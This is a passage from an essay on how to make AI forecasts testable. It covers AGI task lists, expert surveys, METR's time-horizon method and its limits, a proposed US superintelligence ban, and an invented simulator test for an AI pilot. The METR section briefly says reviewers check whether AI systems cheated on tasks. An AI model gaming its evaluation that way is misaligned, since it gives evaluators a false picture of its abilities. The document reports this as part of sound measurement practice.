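7. Translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

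The other three are to write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays that could win an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, all with little or no human involvement.

Marcus and Brundage set the threshold at eight, which AGI Society describes as their standard for strong evidence of the "G" in AGI. A system that did all seven skilled tasks perfectly would score only seven, so an AI can reach the threshold only by doing at least one thing that would win a human a famous prize. With a threshold of seven, the list would test for broad competence.

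The tasks also differ in how easily a judge could tell whether a machine has completed them. A computer can check a formal proof, and the translation of Fermat's Last Theorem is already good evidence on that task, though one famous proof doesn't establish the wider claim about "arbitrary" proofs. Whether a book is "Pulitzer-caliber" depends on taste. That claim would be easier to test if experienced jurors ranked the machine's book mixed in with the books from a past shortlist, without having read any of them before.

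### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents shows how much wording can matter. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called "high-level machine intelligence". Others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, which it called "full automation of labor". Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption.

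The median forecast gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. The 69-year gap makes little sense, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

Different people answered the two questions, so few can have contradicted themselves. The group asked about occupations also had to consider specific ones first, such as surgeon and retail salesperson, and may have thought of difficulties that the word "task" didn't bring to mind. Whatever the reason for the difference, the survey is poor evidence for either date. Both dates had also moved a great deal in a year, from 2060 and 2164 in the 2022 survey. The later dates are now mainly of historical interest, since respondents gave them when GPT-4 was new.

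In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute used a more careful milestone. It asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. This question specifies which humans AI must outperform and leaves out jobs that would need robots. Assuming the milestone is reached this century, the median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction.

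The word "every" makes this a forecast of when AI will pass the 90th percentile in the last occupation. Suppose AI did so in half of these occupations by 2030, in 95% by 2035 and in the last one, perhaps diplomacy, in 2050. A forecast of 2050 would be exactly right, but an accountant would learn almost nothing from it about when her own work might change. The forecast also assumes that this will happen "this century", which excludes any probability that it takes longer and so makes the dates earlier than they would otherwise be.

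Some forecasters define a milestone by what a company would choose. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) expects a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. It defines this roughly as the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers with no AI. This definition covers tacit skills that no list of tasks would include, because a company would notice losing them. But no company is likely to face that choice, so a judge would have to guess what it would do. The paper's 2027 date doesn't directly contradict the Institute's 2050 date, since AI could replace researchers long before it could replace every kind of professional.

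### How METR measures a time horizon

METR avoids choosing a finish line and measures how far along a scale each model has come. The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it gets the number:

1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long, because √(1 × 4) = 2.
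2. The AI system attempts each task six times, with generally the same instructions and tools. Reviewers look for cases in which it cheated.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. This means that each doubling counts as an equal step, so going from one hour to two is the same distance as going from eight hours to sixteen. The curve has a simple form:

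odds of success = (time horizon ÷ length of task)^k

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and k determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, released in 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's results as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and 137 minutes is about 5.5 times 25 minutes, so k has to be about 0.81, because 5.5^0.81 is about 4. The formula then gives the rest of the curve:

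| Length of task for a skilled person | GPT-5's predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |
| 40 hours | 9% |

Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% shortened the time horizon by a factor of 5.5. Extending the curve to 99% would give a horizon of about half a minute, though METR doesn't publish that figure because measuring it would require many more very short tasks. A 50% horizon is of little use to an employer who needs work to be right 99 times in 100.

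The 50% figure is an average across two-hour tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer whose work fell in the first group would have found it very reliable.

METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, a tenfold rise in a year. If the latest models' curves had the same shape as GPT-5's, a horizon of 27 hours at 50% success would be about 5 hours at 80%.

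A number like this lets forecasters check their predictions. On January 14, 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be above 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above 40. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) decided that this was much too low, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had already reached about 12 hours. By November the figure was 27 hours, fairly close to her original prediction.

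METR had changed the tasks by then, though, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. It had also changed them in January. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 models, most of them within the old margins of error. So a forecast in these units should name the version of the test.

### How exact the horizon is

The estimates are rough for long tasks. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test contained few tasks long enough for it to fail. Timing people on such tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

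The human times are also a source of error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that correcting for noise in them might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed. Counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026). A consistent error as large as the differences between the people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless METR happened to time stronger people on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

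Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that benchmarks can usually rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another. Fithian's result suggests that this objection also applies to time, even though time is a more meaningful unit than a test score.

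### What the horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. In other fields, METR found that horizons grew at similar rates but differed greatly in length. METR compares AI with somebody new to the project, such as a freelancer, because the tasks don't depend on earlier conversations or knowledge of the firm. An employee who knows the project might do the same work in far less time. METR counts 1,000 one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, so solving them wouldn't demonstrate a 1,000-hour horizon.

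Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests scored it. Its November update therefore added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

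*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with what OpenAI and Google reported about their internal work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The writer Ramez Naam thinks this gap discredits forecasts based on the trend. The comparison is a good reason not to read "27 hours" as 27 hours of anybody's job. It doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly, since the companies' figures come from different tasks and OpenAI's count any help from a person as a failure. Success on the paid projects in the Remote Labor Index also rose steeply.

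### A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence

Vague criteria matter more when they determine who can go to prison. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, or one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or could easily be modified to do so. Companies that broke the law would face a "corporate death penalty", and people would face up to 20 years in prison.

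The second definition lacks most of the parts of a testable claim. It doesn't specify which humans, how broad a range, which tools or how often the system must succeed. Under a loose reading, it could cover language models that people already use. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, an Associated Press report (Cappelletti, 2026), describes the definition as covering systems that exceed human ability, which would exclude a system that only matches people.

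The bill would also ban "precursors", which *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, describes as any characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

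Reason argues that this would outlaw current AI. Its best evidence is that the sponsors, when they announced the bill, said today's models can hack into computers in this way and "can automate research to build smarter AI". By their own description, existing systems have at least two of the banned traits. A court would have to decide whether "greatly" covers, for example, the roughly doubled pace of progress that METR estimated at Anthropic. The word "automate" has no such qualifier, though a court could still ask how much of the research a system has to do.

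Supporters answer by stressing the size of the danger rather than by reading the text more narrowly. Sanders told the Associated Press that "it doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports the bill because he thinks superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and nobody should gamble on it. Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building machines that people can't control. In any case, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems.

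This is a coherent argument for a broad law. If today's models are already steps toward something catastrophic, the law's supporters would want its definition to cover them. But this leaves Reason's charge unanswered, and voters who hear "a ban on superintelligence" may not realize that the ban could cover a product they use at work.

The first trait could become much more testable. For example, a law could apply when an independent evaluator finds that AI has tripled a company's rate of progress on a fixed set of research problems, compared with a stated earlier period. But a company could stop just short of an exact threshold, or find a dangerous route that the test doesn't cover. Traffic law handles this problem with both a speed limit and an offense of reckless driving, which can apply even to a driver under the limit. An AI law could likewise combine measured thresholds with a regulator's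 power to act on dangers that nobody had listed.

### "An AI could be the pilot"

The claim that an AI could be an airliner's pilot sounds specific, but it could mean that the AI holds a course, which autopilots do already, or that it does everything an autopilot leaves to the crew, from negotiating with controllers to deciding where to land with a sick passenger. Here is an invented example of resolution criteria for the stronger claim. The forecast comes true if an AI system passes the following test by December 31, 2032:

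- **Task.** The system does the work of both pilots on a passenger jet from gate to gate. This includes talking to controllers, cabin crew and the airline.
- **Conditions and tools.** It flies a full-motion simulator with the displays, radio and manuals that a crew would have. Its developers can't change it once the test begins, and they never see the scenarios in advance.
- **Scenarios.** There are 200 flights. On 40 of them nothing goes wrong. The other 160 contain unannounced failures, 40 each involving instruments, damage to the aircraft, people aboard, and weather or traffic. Instructors write these after the developers have handed over the system, and a quarter have no published procedure.
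- **Standard of comparison.** Fifty qualified airline crews fly 20 of the flights each, also without warning, so that five crews attempt every scenario.
- **Success rate.** On the 160 flights with failures, the system succeeds at least as often as the crews do. It is no more than 10 percentage points behind them in any of the four groups, and it completes all 40 normal flights.
- **Cost.** Running the system costs no more than two pilots' pay for the same hours.
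- **Human help.** Nobody advises the system except the people who would normally talk to a crew, and the same actors play those people for both.
- **Judge.** Three examiners with no ties to the developer score each flight from the flight data and a transcript, without knowing who flew it. They check whether everyone would have survived and whether the decisions were reasonable.

If nobody runs the test by the deadline, the forecast is void, not false, because the system may have the ability even if nobody funded the simulators needed to test it.

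The failures have to be unannounced because recognizing a problem is often the hardest part, as it was for the Air France crew. The test also includes normal flights to detect a system that passes the emergencies by treating every flicker on a display as an emergency.

The pass mark is based on how human crews perform because some scenarios may be so bad that no crew survives them, and a system shouldn't fail the test for losing those too. Suppose the crews succeed on 85% of the flights with failures, which is 34 out of 40 in each group. A system that succeeds on all 120 flights in three of the groups, but on only 20 of the 40 that involve people aboard, would have 140 successes out of 160, or 87.5%. It would beat the crews overall but still fail the test, because its 50% success rate in that one group is more than 10 points below the crews' 85%. Without the rule about groups, an airline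 might learn too late that the system handles engine failures well but medical emergencies badly.

Luck would also affect the result, since a system exactly as good as the crews would score below their overall average about half the time. The forecaster could allow a margin of five points, but this might pass a system that was slightly worse than the crews.

Passing would not show that the system is safe enough to carry passengers. At two hours each, 200 flights total 400 hours, far too few to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion standard for automatic landing systems on airliners. The test also doesn't determine who would be responsible for an accident. "A regulator lets an airline carry passengers with no human pilot" is therefore a separate claim that needs its own criteria. A forecaster could, without contradiction, give the simulator test a 60% chance by 2032 and the regulator's permission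 a 2% chance.
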